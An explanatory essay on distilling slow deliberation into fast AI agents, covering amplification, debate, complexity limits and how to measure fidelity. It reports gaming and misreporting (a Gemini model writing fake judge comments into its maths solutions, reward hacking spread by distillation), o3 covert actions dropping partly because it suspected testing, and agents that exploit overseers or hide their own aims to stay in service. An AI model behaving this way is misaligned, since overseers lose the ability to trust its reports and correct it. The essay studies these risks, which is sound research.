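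In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several words. The slow method was right 44.5% of the time, and the distilled model 98%. The distilled model could do better because filtering kept only the slow method's most consistent answers as training labels, and these were much better than its typical attempts. Wrong answers to a spelling task tend to differ from one another, so an answer that keeps coming up is probably correct. Comparing the distilled model with single slow answers would have shown frequent disagreement, and the distilled model would have been right in nearly all of those cases.

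The recipe failed on school mathematics problems. Written steps had helped the model a great deal on these problems, but training on the final answers didn't teach it to solve them without those steps. Some of the problems may need more consecutive steps than the network can perform in one pass, a limit that researchers have studied theoretically.

Later training methods often keep the reasoning in the label, which can defeat the purpose of training a network to decide quickly. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) compares open-weight models with thinking mode on and off, before and after several kinds of training. The table below gives the average length of one model's responses after 200 training steps.

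| Training | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,556 tokens | 3,719 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning in thinking mode | 17,742 | 3,604 |
| Reinforcement learning with thinking off | 17,855 | 4,348 |
| Supervised training | 13,871 | 14,028 |
| Self-distillation from the thinking mode, first version | 19,814 | 16,518 |
| Self-distillation from the thinking mode, second version | 20,711 | 18,560 |

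After supervised training, turning thinking off no longer saved any tokens. After the second version of self-distillation, the model wrote more with thinking off than the original model had with thinking on, which made it about five times slower in that mode. After reinforcement learning, responses with thinking off stayed close to their original length.

Even the untrained model wrote 3,719 tokens with its thinking switched off. A response that long has plenty of room to work through a problem, so we learn little about what a model can do in one pass by comparing the two modes.

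*Compute as Teacher* avoided this problem by comparing computation as well as quality but, like most work on language models, it did not measure agreement.

In *Program Distillation* (2026), a language model does all the slow reasoning in advance, proposing candidates over many rounds, and the result is an ordinary program that makes decisions without the model. Claude Opus 5 used 645 rounds, the most of any model in the comparison. People can read such a program and trace a disagreement with the slow process to a particular line, which they can't do with a network. But the method requires decisions that can be written as rules, and rules may not capture something like a client's mood.

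### What a model can do in a single pass

To measure how much reasoning a language model can do without writing it down, researchers must allow it to write only the answer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested models this way in December 2025 on fairly easy mathematics problems. He sorted the problems by how long a typical entrant in a high-school competition would need to solve them, then found the solving time at which a model gets half of them right. That time was about three and a half minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and for the best models it had been doubling roughly every nine months.

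Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the three and a half minutes could be off by a good deal. Errors in the estimates affect the trend less, because the same estimates apply to every model. The trend suggests that networks are absorbing longer stretches of reasoning as they improve, even though nobody sets out to distil any particular deliberation into them.

Three and a half minutes is still far less than a week, or even the day of thought in Christiano's figures. Mathematics results may also overstate how well the models do on other tasks, since they were trained on many worked problems but few records of people deliberating for a week over everyday decisions, such as when to hold a meeting. The test measures accuracy rather than agreement. Accuracy is a fair substitute in arithmetic, where two people who think for three minutes will usually agree, but less so for something like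 a tactful reply, where they often disagree.

Written reasoning doesn't always lead to better decisions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) reported no known language model that had reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words. Chess networks that learned from a search play far better without writing any words. How useful a slow process is as a teacher depends on whether its extra steps improve the decision, as the search's steps did in chess.

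### Reasoning about written rules

Developers also use slow reasoning to teach models how to behave. The slow process here is a model that is given a set of written rules and takes time to apply them.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, describes the earliest well-known method. A model answers a request that invites harmful behaviour, criticises its answer against a principle from a short written list, and writes a better one. It may repeat the criticism and revision several times. The researchers then train a model to give the final version straight away, without the intermediate drafts and criticisms. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its preferences supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

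This closely fits the idea of acceleration. The reference process is the round of criticism and revision, the training label is the last draft, and the fast agent answers without writing the earlier drafts. Bai and colleagues evaluated the result mainly by asking people which answers they found more helpful and less harmful. That is a sensible way to judge an assistant, but it doesn't show whether the trained model writes what the original would have written after several revisions.

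OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, from December 2024, keeps more of the slow process. A reasoning model receives a request with the relevant safety rules and works through them in writing before it answers. A second model, which can also see the rules, grades the results. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model on the best examples, including their reasoning. Reinforcement learning follows, with the grader supplying the reward. The trained model recalls the rules from memory and reasons about them each time.

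Such a model therefore no longer has to read the rules, but it still does most of the thinking, as in Zhang and colleagues' *SIGMA*. To turn it into a fully fast agent, developers would need to drop the reasoning from the training label, as Yu and colleagues did, and then test which judgments the model can still make. The chess results suggest testing rare cases first, where a rule that is usually right has an exception.

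Researchers could measure agreement here fairly easily by giving the original model the rules and time to reason about each request, then counting how often the trained model reaches the same decision without the rules. Published evaluations concentrate on how often a model breaks the rules or refuses a harmless request, but two models could break the rules equally often and still make different decisions on many borderline requests.

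In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, used deliberative alignment to train models against covert actions such as withholding or distorting important information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model remarked more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this belief by itself made covert actions rarer, so the fall is partly due to the model suspecting that it was being tested.

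## Which decisions cannot be sped up?

Better training might close much of the gap between a chess network and its search, but no fast agent can fully match a reference process that has no limits. For every fast agent, there is a question that it gets wrong and that HCH, the endless tree of Hughs consulting one another, could answer correctly. The proof comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

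### How far the slow process could reach

Complexity theorists look at how the cost of solving a problem grows with *n*, the length of the question.

| Class | What a solver may use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Time that grows as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³ | Sorting a list |
| PSPACE | Memory that grows as a fixed power of *n*, and any amount of time | Perfect play at Go on boards of any size, with a limit on turns |
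| EXP | Time that grows exponentially, such as 2^*n* | Whether a program will answer yes within *t* steps, where *t* may have many digits |

Problems in P are usually treated as the ones that can be solved fast. If *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. The same computer would need 40 trillion years for 2^100 steps. A small memory can support a very long computation, because a counter with 100 binary digits runs through 2^100 values before it repeats. PSPACE contains P, and EXP contains PSPACE.

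In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used these classes to study a training method in which two AI agents argue in front of a human judge. They replaced the judge with a program in P. They proved that for every problem in PSPACE, some such judge will reach the right answer if both agents play as well as possible.

One example is counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16, but suppose an agent called Alice claims there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Her opponent, Bob, says the second figure is wrong. Alice has to split that range, so she claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second half again, and she claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. When Bob challenges the last pair, she has to name a prime, and says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Each round halves the range, so 100 rounds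 are enough for a range of 2^100 numbers.

The judge's work is easy, but an honest Alice has to know the true count before the debate starts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes the same imbalance in a 1992 result. A fast program can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a prover, but the prover may need unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues match amplification to PSPACE too, as long as the number of levels in the tree grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Hubinger also places weak HCH at PSPACE in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. In his proof, Hugh follows a program one step at a time and copies the program's whole memory into each new question, so the memory has to fit in a question.

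Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, avoids the copying. Hugh now receives questions such as "what is in memory cell *j* after step *i*?" He asks about the same cell and a few related details after step *i* − 1, then applies one rule of the program. Even if *i* is as large as 2^100, it has only 31 digits, so it fits in a question. Weak HCH can therefore solve every problem in EXP, but the chain of questions can be 2^100 levels deep. With the pointers of strong HCH, the memory can be any size, and the tree can answer every question that some program is guaranteed to answer eventually. These results are lower bounds, so the schemes might be able to solve more problems.

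Hubinger assumes that Hugh can do whatever a program in P can do, that training finds the best possible model and that the model can use any amount of computation. Under these assumptions, Hugh could give instructions that make a perfectly trained model answer every question in the class correctly. A fast model could not do this for EXP.

### Why some question defeats every fast agent

The obstacle is the *time hierarchy theorem* (1965). HCH can use Hubinger's method to answer every question of the form "will this program answer yes within *t* steps?" Suppose that a fast agent, F, could also answer every such question correctly.

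A programmer could then write a contrary program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it asks F whether that program, run on its own text, will answer yes within 2^*n* steps, where *n* is the length of the text. D then gives the opposite answer. The programmer runs D on its own text:

- If F predicts yes, D answers no, so F was wrong.
- If F predicts no, D answers yes. D finishes within the limit because F is fast and 2^*n* eventually outgrows any fixed power of *n* (the programmer can add blank lines to D to make *n* large enough). F was wrong again.

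So no deterministic procedure in P can answer everything in EXP. This holds even for a much larger network, or one that writes pages of reasoning first, as long as its total time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The theorem doesn't settle what happens if an agent answers partly at random, or if developers build a new, bigger network for each length of question.

Theorists believe the same gap exists for PSPACE but have not proved it. The time hierarchy theorem shows that P is smaller than EXP, so P must be smaller than PSPACE, or PSPACE smaller than EXP, or both. If P equalled PSPACE, it would also equal NP, the class of problems whose solutions a fast program can check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he firmly believes P and NP differ but does not expect a proof in his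 lifetime.

Theorists can prove only much weaker results about PSPACE. According to *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space* (2025), some problems that need memory only in proportion to *n* take nearly *n*² time on a standard model of a computer. Because *n*² is a fixed power of *n*, this result does not rule out that these problems are in P.

Beliefs about which problems are hard can also be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that many other hardness results relied on. A month later, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that the algebraic complexity classes VP and VNP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this result as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, long considered a warm-up for proving it.

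### Ordinary decisions

The theorem guarantees that a fast agent gets some questions wrong, but it doesn't show that those questions come up in practice. D, for example, is constructed only to contradict F, and no client will send it to the assistant.

Complexity results also describe what happens as questions grow without limit, whereas real questions have a limited size. The refuted hypothesis, for example, concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that a list of simple conditions all hold. It stated that the time needed must grow like 2^(*cn*) for some positive constant *c*. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Fortnow's blog, explains that OpenAI's algorithm is faster than this for every *c* once the input is large enough. But Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every combination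 unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store.

Programs that solve practical cases of 3-SAT quickly had existed for years before this. Fortnow's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) describes how software now solves or closely approximates many real cases of problems that textbooks once treated as intractable. A commenter on Hubinger's post gave two examples of a problem's complexity class not matching its difficulty in practice. He could solve any 3-SAT-like problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is thought to be hard. He couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

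Good approximations help a fast agent match the quality of the slow deliberation's decision more than they help it reach the same decision. For example, a delivery route only 1% longer than the shortest one may visit the towns in a completely different order.

The complexity results weaken the usual safety arguments for HCH and debate. Another commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that these arguments describe perfectly trained models. If those models could solve problems outside P, nobody can build them, and the arguments don't show that the models people can build are safe. Hubinger accepted that the arguments may not carry over, but didn't think this was necessarily bad for the schemes. Designers therefore need guarantees that hold for imperfect models.

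### Steps that must come one after another

Some ordinary questions are hard for a network to answer immediately because of how it is built. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the words of the input in parallel. A longer input gives each layer more work, but the number of sequential steps stays the same.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems that need very little memory, if the precision of its numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. This set of problems is known to be smaller than PSPACE, so the gap that is unproved for fast programs in general is proved for such transformers.

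Following a chain of pointers shows the difficulty. Suppose each of eight boxes contains a slip with the number of another box. Box 1 points to 6, 6 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 7, 7 to 4 and 4 to 1. The obvious way to find where seven slips lead from box 1 is to do seven look-ups in a row, going through boxes 6, 3, 8, 2, 5 and 7 to box 4.

Doing half the steps and then the other half, as in the shuffling puzzle, takes fewer rounds if the network handles all the boxes at once. In one round, it computes where two slips lead from every box. In the next, it combines those results to find where four slips lead. To follow seven slips from box 1, it can then follow four to box 2, two more to box 7, and one more to box 4. Twenty rounds of doubling would cover a chain of more than a million slips. About six are enough for the 63-shuffle puzzle, which helps explain how a nine-layer network could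 learn to answer it in one pass. A network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few rounds as the chain gets longer, but Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that some related problems become solvable if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

Doubling stops working when each step depends on too much of what came before. Suppose each box also contains a number to add to a running total, and a complicated rule uses the whole total to choose the next box. The network would then have to prepare a two-slip answer for every combination of box and total, which means 8,000 answers if the total has up to three digits and 8 trillion if it has up to twelve. Someone who follows the boxes one by one needs to remember only the current box and total.

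A language model can do the same if it writes its progress down. It writes "box 6, total 417", and the next pass reads this line and takes one more step. A thousand-step chain takes about a thousand short lines. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The same year, Chen, Peng and Wu proved, without relying on unproved conjectures, that a task of *L* dependent steps is exponentially harder for a left-to-right transformer with *L* layers than for one with *L* + 1.

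Distillation that keeps only the final answer can therefore set a target the network can't reach. More examples won't fix this, and the network will learn whatever guess matches the labels most often. If that guess is right 90% of the time, the training results will look good, but the other 10% may be the cases where the intermediate steps mattered. The assistant's emails probably require few chains of a thousand steps, but a decision about a contract might require one if each clause changes how to read the next.

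### Facts that thought cannot supply

Even unlimited computation can't answer a question if the necessary facts are missing. Christiano's example on Arbital is "Exactly how much does Mars weigh?" A person's considered judgment will be accurate only if they already know enough to work out the answer, or can collect the information in a few days. The oracle adds only more of the same person's judgment. Christiano treats the result of a sufficiently complex computation as the same kind of empirical fact.

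He doubts that this is a real drawback for a machine that asks what to do. If the decision depends on the mass of Mars, the right answer may be to run an experiment. We could define considered judgment to include the results of all possible experiments, but the machine would still have to run the experiment before it could act on the result.

It can be easier to speed up a decision than to speed up getting the answer it depends on. An assistant that needs to know whether an engineer has booked Thursday off can't find out by thinking. After a week of thought it would still have to message the engineer, and a fast agent can learn to send that message in a second. The engineer may then take an hour to reply, however fast the model is.

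### When the world changes during the deliberation

A week of thought about a Monday email would end after the Thursday meeting. Christiano's definition avoids this problem by holding the person's surroundings fixed. The ideal answer is then what the person would conclude after a week of thinking about the information available at ten to five on Monday.

Real labels are harder to limit to what was known when the decision was made. Suppose the client asks for "nine o'clock" while travelling, and there is a 60% chance that they mean London time and a 40% chance that they mean Singapore time. An overseer who spends a week on the label learns during that week which one was right and records it. Across many such emails, the labels will be "London" or "Singapore", but never "which time zone do you mean?", because the overseer already knows the answer. A model that imitates these labels will pick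 London and be wrong 40% of the time.

An overseer's hindsight can do less harm in training on scores than in imitation, because the overseer can give caution a small penalty, as Hugh did in the bridge example. If asking scores 0.8 and a right guess scores 1, guessing London has an expected score of only 0.6, so the agent asks. For imitation, developers would have to give the overseer a record of what was known when the email arrived and keep later news from them.

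The agent's information can also go out of date. In Christiano's design, the prediction program needs regular readings from its surroundings. Without them it should still make reasonable predictions, but they will be worse whenever the person's judgment depends on something recent. If the engineer moves to a nearer time zone in June, a model trained in May will keep offering four o'clock, as a week of thought would have concluded in May, unless somebody includes the move in its input.

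### The best answer within a budget

Christiano expected realistic predictors to force a more modest aim, which he called trying to produce the "most right" answer. One way to make this precise is to fix a budget *B*, such as one second on a particular computer. Among all the agents that stay within *B*, developers look for the one with the lowest value of

E[ℓ(π(*Q*), *J*(*Q*))]

Here π(*Q*) is the agent's answer to a question *Q*, *J*(*Q*) is the ideal answer, and ℓ is the loss from answering π(*Q*) when *J*(*Q*) is right. E is the average over the questions the agent will receive, so a question like D's has almost no weight.

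The choice of ℓ matters as much as the budget. Suppose one agent departs from the ideal answer on 5% of emails, always trivially, with a loss of 1 each time. Another departs on only 2%, but offends the client each time, with a loss of 100. Their average losses are 0.05 and 2, so the first agent is a much better substitute, even though it agrees with the ideal answer less often. Developers can calculate this average only on the labels they have.

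An agent with limited time should also report how sure it is. For the email, it might give a 70% chance that a week of thought would lead to four o'clock, 20% to Friday at ten and 10% to something else. The same applies to calculations the agent has no time to do. A quick formula gives more than the first 40 digits of the number of primes below 10^100, but there is no known quick way to tell whether that number is even. A well-trained agent would state the leading digits confidently and give a probability of about 50% for "even".

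Irving and colleagues want the judge in a debate to reward an agent that admits ignorance, but only if it can defend the admission. Suppose the question is who will win a long game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice can say that the game will take too long to settle, but she then has to play it against Bob. Her admission stands if she survives all 100 moves, but if Bob wins within them, he has shown that she was wrong to give up.

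If an agent didn't have to defend its claims of ignorance, it could avoid every hard question by saying it didn't know. Developers would notice an agent that did this constantly, but they might miss one that answered confidently when it should have admitted ignorance, if its opponent could not expose the mistake.

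## Does the fast agent decide as the slow process would?

Even if developers train the best email agent their budget allows, and it reproduces nearly all of its training labels, its answers could still differ from those a week of thought would produce. This could happen for four reasons, which need different remedies.

The ordinary reason is *approximation error*. The agent has seen plenty of similar emails but gets a few wrong because the network is too small or the examples are too few. A larger network and more examples usually help.

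An agent can also receive *unfamiliar inputs*. If every client in the training emails worked in Europe, the agent may never have learned that Thursday afternoon in London is already Friday in Auckland. It would appear highly accurate until it received an email from a client in New Zealand.

*Exploitation* happens when the agent learns to profit from the overseer's mistakes. If overseers give high marks to any reply that sounds considerate, the agent can learn to sound considerate and stop checking calendars, and more training makes this worse. The Gemini model that wrote fake judge comments into its mathematics solutions had learned something similar. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that exploitation is more likely when the helper's output is the training signal, as in approval training. In the best case, iterated amplification could steer the optimisation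 away from inputs that might fool the helper.

Lastly, the agent might *pursue aims of its own* and match the labels only to stay in service. It could answer every training email as a faithful agent would, then behave differently once an email gives it access to the company's bank account. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the general danger that an agent performs well in training, but some input leads it to behave in a highly unacceptable way after release.

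Agreement figures don't show why an agent departs from the reference process. An agent that departs on 1% of emails may be making random slips or exploiting its overseer.

### How small errors grow

Iterated amplification can turn a tiny error rate into a large one. Suppose each label depends on ten calls to the current agent, any wrong call spoils the label, and the next agent copies the labels perfectly. If the current agent is wrong with probability ε, the next one is wrong with probability

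1 − (1 − ε)^10

which is about 10ε while ε is small. An agent that starts with one error in a million has one in 100,000 after the first round. After six rounds it is wrong 63% of the time, and after seven almost always.

Independent checks reverse this growth. Suppose each label is the majority answer of three separate teams. If each team is wrong with probability *p*, and the teams fail independently, the label is wrong with probability about 3*p*². The error rate then falls from round to round, as long as the first agent gets fewer than about one in 300 answers wrong.

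But teams often fail together. The last column of the table assumes that a fifth of each team's errors are common to all three teams.

| Rounds | No checks | Three independent teams | Three teams that share a fifth of their errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3.3 billion | 1 in 500,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 37 quadrillion | 1 in 250,000 |
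| 4 | 1 in 100 | Practically never | 1 in 62,000 |
| 6 | 63% | Practically never | 1 in 16,000 |

Voting removes almost all the separate errors but none of the shared ones. Without voting, each round would multiply the error rate by ten, so even with voting the rate keeps growing if more than a tenth of the errors are shared.

Christiano worried about failures of this kind in 2016, because each agent in ALBA's hierarchy helps to oversee the next. He warned that the chance of failure could quickly approach 1 even if it started out exponentially small, and that such cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach. His ALBA program therefore has three agents discuss a decision, propose an action each, and vote by marking all the proposals they approve of. The program then picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

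The agents vote on approval because many different decisions may be good. Christiano gives the example of a hundred possible answers, of which 99 are good. If agents with good answers can't recognise each other's as good, no vote can bring the error rate below 1%. The agents also need roughly equal abilities, since one clever and hostile agent could talk the other two into a bad choice. Time spent arguing also leaves less time for thinking, so some of the capability gained through amplification is lost.

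The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a wrong answer from the agent doesn't always make the label wrong. If the agent answered that 36 kilograms of salt dissolve in a litre of water, the person comparing salt with sugar would probably notice the mistake.

Distillation can also remove errors. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* describes a small repeat of the 2018 puzzle experiments, with an overseer deliberately made to fail some of the time. The trained agent became more reliable than its overseer, probably because random errors follow no pattern, so a network that learns the pattern in the correct labels does not reproduce many of them. The network will still learn any mistake that the overseer makes every time, because consistent mistakes do form a pattern.

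### Finding a second opinion

Three copies of one agent are poor checks on each other. If none of them has learned about the time in Auckland, all three will vote for the wrong day.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how far models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for agreement expected by chance. It finds that the mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. Dung and Mai raise the same question about safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Combining several imperfect techniques is a common strategy, but its value depends on whether they fail under the same conditions.

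Engineers of fault-tolerant systems sometimes use a different kind of second opinion. Littlewood and Rushby (2011) analyse systems that pair a complex component, which surely contains faults, with one so simple and thoroughly analysed that its makers can plausibly claim it is perfect. For the email agent, the simple component could be a rule that blocks any meeting between midnight and six in an attendee's time zone. The rule isn't derived from the labels, so it can't have picked up their mistakes. But such rules cover only what somebody thought to write down, and they won't catch a tactless reply.

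A chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger system, can fail at any link. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models such chains with Elo ratings and calculates how many levels give the best chance of success. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and the success rate is even lower for stronger systems.

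### Copying the teacher too closely

Researchers who study distillation rarely have a reference process to compare with. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) created one by treating the answers of one language model, the "oracle", as correct. They trained a second model, the teacher, to imitate the oracle, and a third, the student, to imitate the teacher. The student corresponds to the fast agent, and the teacher supplies its training labels.

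One experiment used summaries of news articles and trained the student for up to 50 passes through the data. When the teacher's answers came from a fixed set, the student's outputs kept moving closer to the teacher's. At first they also moved closer to the oracle's, but later they moved away. The student was learning the teacher's flaws, which Tiapkin and colleagues call *teacher hacking*.

The effect disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every pass. Using more varied articles, or two or three answers for each article, reduced it, and it did not appear in the first one to three passes. In the 2018 puzzles, Christiano and colleagues used each label about ten times but kept replacing old labels with new ones, which may have helped prevent the effect in a similar way.

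Teacher hacking also left a trace that developers could see without an oracle. With fresh answers, the distance between student and teacher shrank along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. With the fixed set, the curve departed from that line at about the time the hacking began. This is a useful warning sign because nobody has an oracle for a week of thought about an email. It can show that a student has begun to copy the teacher's flaws, but not how far the teacher was from the oracle.

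### Traits that the labels don't show

Labels can also pass on something that has nothing to do with the task. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they named *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure:

1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves.
2. The teacher continued lists of random three-digit numbers.
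3. A filter discarded any output that contained something other than numbers.
4. They trained a student, initially the same model as the teacher, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

Before training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. After training, 50.4% did in the best configuration that kept the model's standard opening instructions. When the researchers removed those instructions from the test, the figure was 12.9%. The effect vanished when they trained the entire network instead of using LoRA, a method that leaves the original network unchanged and learns a small addition to it. They therefore consider it a fragile side effect of LoRA.

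*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction to love wolves shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student can best reproduce the teacher's numbers by learning the same shift. The transfer works mainly when teacher and student start as the same model, because the direction then means the same thing in both. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since observed transfer between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects.

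A student model can pick up its teacher's unrelated preferences even when it trains only on correct answers. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teacher models that favoured a particular animal write solutions to school mathematics problems, then removed every solution that was wrong or mentioned the animal. Training five small open models on the remaining solutions still raised the probability of naming the animal by 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 13.3 points for Gemma 3. The researchers then added a penalty for departing from the original model, which stayed at full strength during the first pass through the data and faded to zero by the end of training. With the penalty, the average rise was only 0.9 points, and the students improved almost as much at mathematics (22.2 points instead of 23.0).

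Cheating can spread in the same way. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a model wrote its training answers under a modified prompt that the trained model never saw. Only acceptable answers were kept for training, but training on them still made cheating more common. According to *Countdown-Code*, a model can learn to cheat on programming tests when as few as 1% of its distillation examples contain cheating.

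A judge's scores can pass on its traits, just as labels can. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write made-up syllables or numbers, which a judge with a favourite animal scored. The student never saw any text from the judge. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the student's preferences moved measurably towards the judge's animal. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourites. The shifts were small. A shift of the size Kim and Choi use as an illustration changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. But judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers also passed on some of those preferences, which matter more than a favourite animal when a model writes an email to a client.

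Iterated amplification meets the main condition for this kind of transfer, because the team that produces the labels contains copies of the model that will learn from them. A trait that an agent picks up in one round could pass to the next through labels that look faultless to any reader. The transfers observed so far are mostly weak and easy to disrupt, and nobody has measured whether they build up over many rounds.

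### Is an inexact imitation good enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, found Christiano's scheme exciting because an exact imitation of a good person would be as trustworthy as that person. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, from 2018, he illustrates the advantage with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Developers can easily test whether the program solves the cube, but not whether it also does something else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. An agent rewarded for passing the first test might write programs with hidden extras like this, whereas an exact imitation of an honest programmer would add nothing that the programmer wouldn't.

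But Yudkowsky argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats the historical master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. The Hex experiments support this. The network picked a different move from its search about half the time, yet it needed only more training positions to become as strong as the search. An AI that perfectly imitated people would probably have to be smarter than they are, and developers would have to trust this powerful system before they could use it to make other systems safe.

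The safety of an inexact imitation depends on how it differs from the original, and Yudkowsky considers three possibilities. An agent whose outputs are numerically close to the person's offers almost no protection against a clever adversary, since changing one digit of an account number can redirect a payment. An agent that behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points should be nearly as safe as Christiano. An agent that people merely can't tell apart from a human might do anything that people can't detect. Only the second kind of similarity would reassure developers, and it is the one they can't test for.

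Christiano agreed that nobody can rely on perfect imitation, and put his hopes in two other lines of work.

*Informed oversight* would give the overseer, who should be smarter than the agent, a view of the agent's reasoning as well as its answer. Suppose the agent offers the client four o'clock because it has worked out that the client's lawyer will be away, making a bad contract easier to push through. An overseer who saw only the answer would see a polite offer. Christiano suggested training a second model that shares the agent's internal parameters and explains the agent's choices, so that the overseer could ask why the agent chose four o'clock and learn about the lawyer.

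The other line of work aims to improve the agent's *worst-case performance*. Developers would search for situations in which the agent is especially likely to do harm, try to prove that it will never do harm, or study its internal workings until they understand why it won't. Christiano considered both problems hard, and wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

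These replies change the goal. Christiano expected the imitations to "mess up all over the place", and wanted to ensure that their mistakes would be harmless. That may be acceptable for the sake of safety, but the agent would no longer decide as the reference process would.

### Advice from an agent nobody trusts

In 2025 Cole Wyeth proposed *adversarially robust augmentation and distillation*, a scheme he developed with help from Abram Demski. It alternates two steps, as Christiano's scheme does, but assumes that the AI advisor may be hostile. In the first step, a person, called the *principal*, works with an *advisor* that is only slightly smarter. Strict rules determine which advice the principal may use, and ideally guarantee that following it will do no harm on average. In the second step, developers train a new agent to imitate the pair. That agent then becomes the principal and works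 with a smarter advisor.

Wyeth illustrates the rules with a bet. The principal can take $6, or draw one of ten coded numbers at random and win $10 if a certain binary digit of the decoded number is 1. Decoding is very hard, but checking a decoded number is easy. If the advisor decodes seven winning numbers, the bet is worth at least $7, so the principal should take it. If the advisor decodes only five winning numbers, the bet might be worth just $5, because a hostile advisor would keep quiet about losing numbers.

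Now suppose the other five numbers use a code even the advisor can't break. The advisor can't be hiding losers it doesn't know about, so the principal can give each of these numbers an even chance. The bet is then worth $7.50, and the principal should take it. The safety of the advice therefore depends on knowing what the advisor can't compute.

Steven Byrnes objected to the distillation step. He thinks imitation captures a snapshot of a person but not how that person learns over months, so the first distillation would lose most of what makes a human useful. He compared this to training a network on records of AlphaZero improving to grandmaster strength, then expecting the network to keep improving without further training. Wyeth replied that better imitation methods should eventually copy the learning too. Byrnes also suggested that the advisors might all share a bad goal and help one another,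 which Wyeth thought unlikely if each came from a separate training run.

Another reader doubted that anybody could prove advice harmless, since a proof seemed to need a mathematical description of human values. Wyeth answered that the proof only has to show the principal does no worse by its own values, whatever they are. Even so, he put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% if developers did everything right.

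Wyeth later came to doubt the plan because a model can do an enormous amount of computation during training and store the results, so limiting how long the advisor may think doesn't limit what it knows. The advisor might already have broken the code in the bet. The scheme also largely assumes that distillation is faithful, so it would protect the principal from bad advice without solving the problem of fidelity.

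### Measuring fidelity without the reference process

Nobody can compare an agent with HCH or with a million years of thought, but developers can compare it with a smaller version of the slow process. A three-level tree in which each person asks ten questions and works for an hour takes 111 hours of labour per email. A test on 100 emails would take 11,100 hours, or five and a half working years, which is expensive but possible. An agent trained for three rounds should give the same answers as this tree. If agreement falls from 95% for a one-level tree to 90% for two levels and 80% for three, developers would have good reason to distrust a ten-round agent.

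They would also see whether the tree's answers stop changing as it grows. If the answers still change with each level, a small tree can't substitute for a large one. A commenter on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* doubts that people could predict the outcome of a very long deliberation. The group would spend much of its time deciding how to deliberate and could change its rules as it went, and different groups might never reach the same conclusion.

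Developers should run the tree twice on some emails, whatever its size. If the two runs agree on only 80% of them, an agent that agrees with a single run on 78% is nearly as faithful as it could be.

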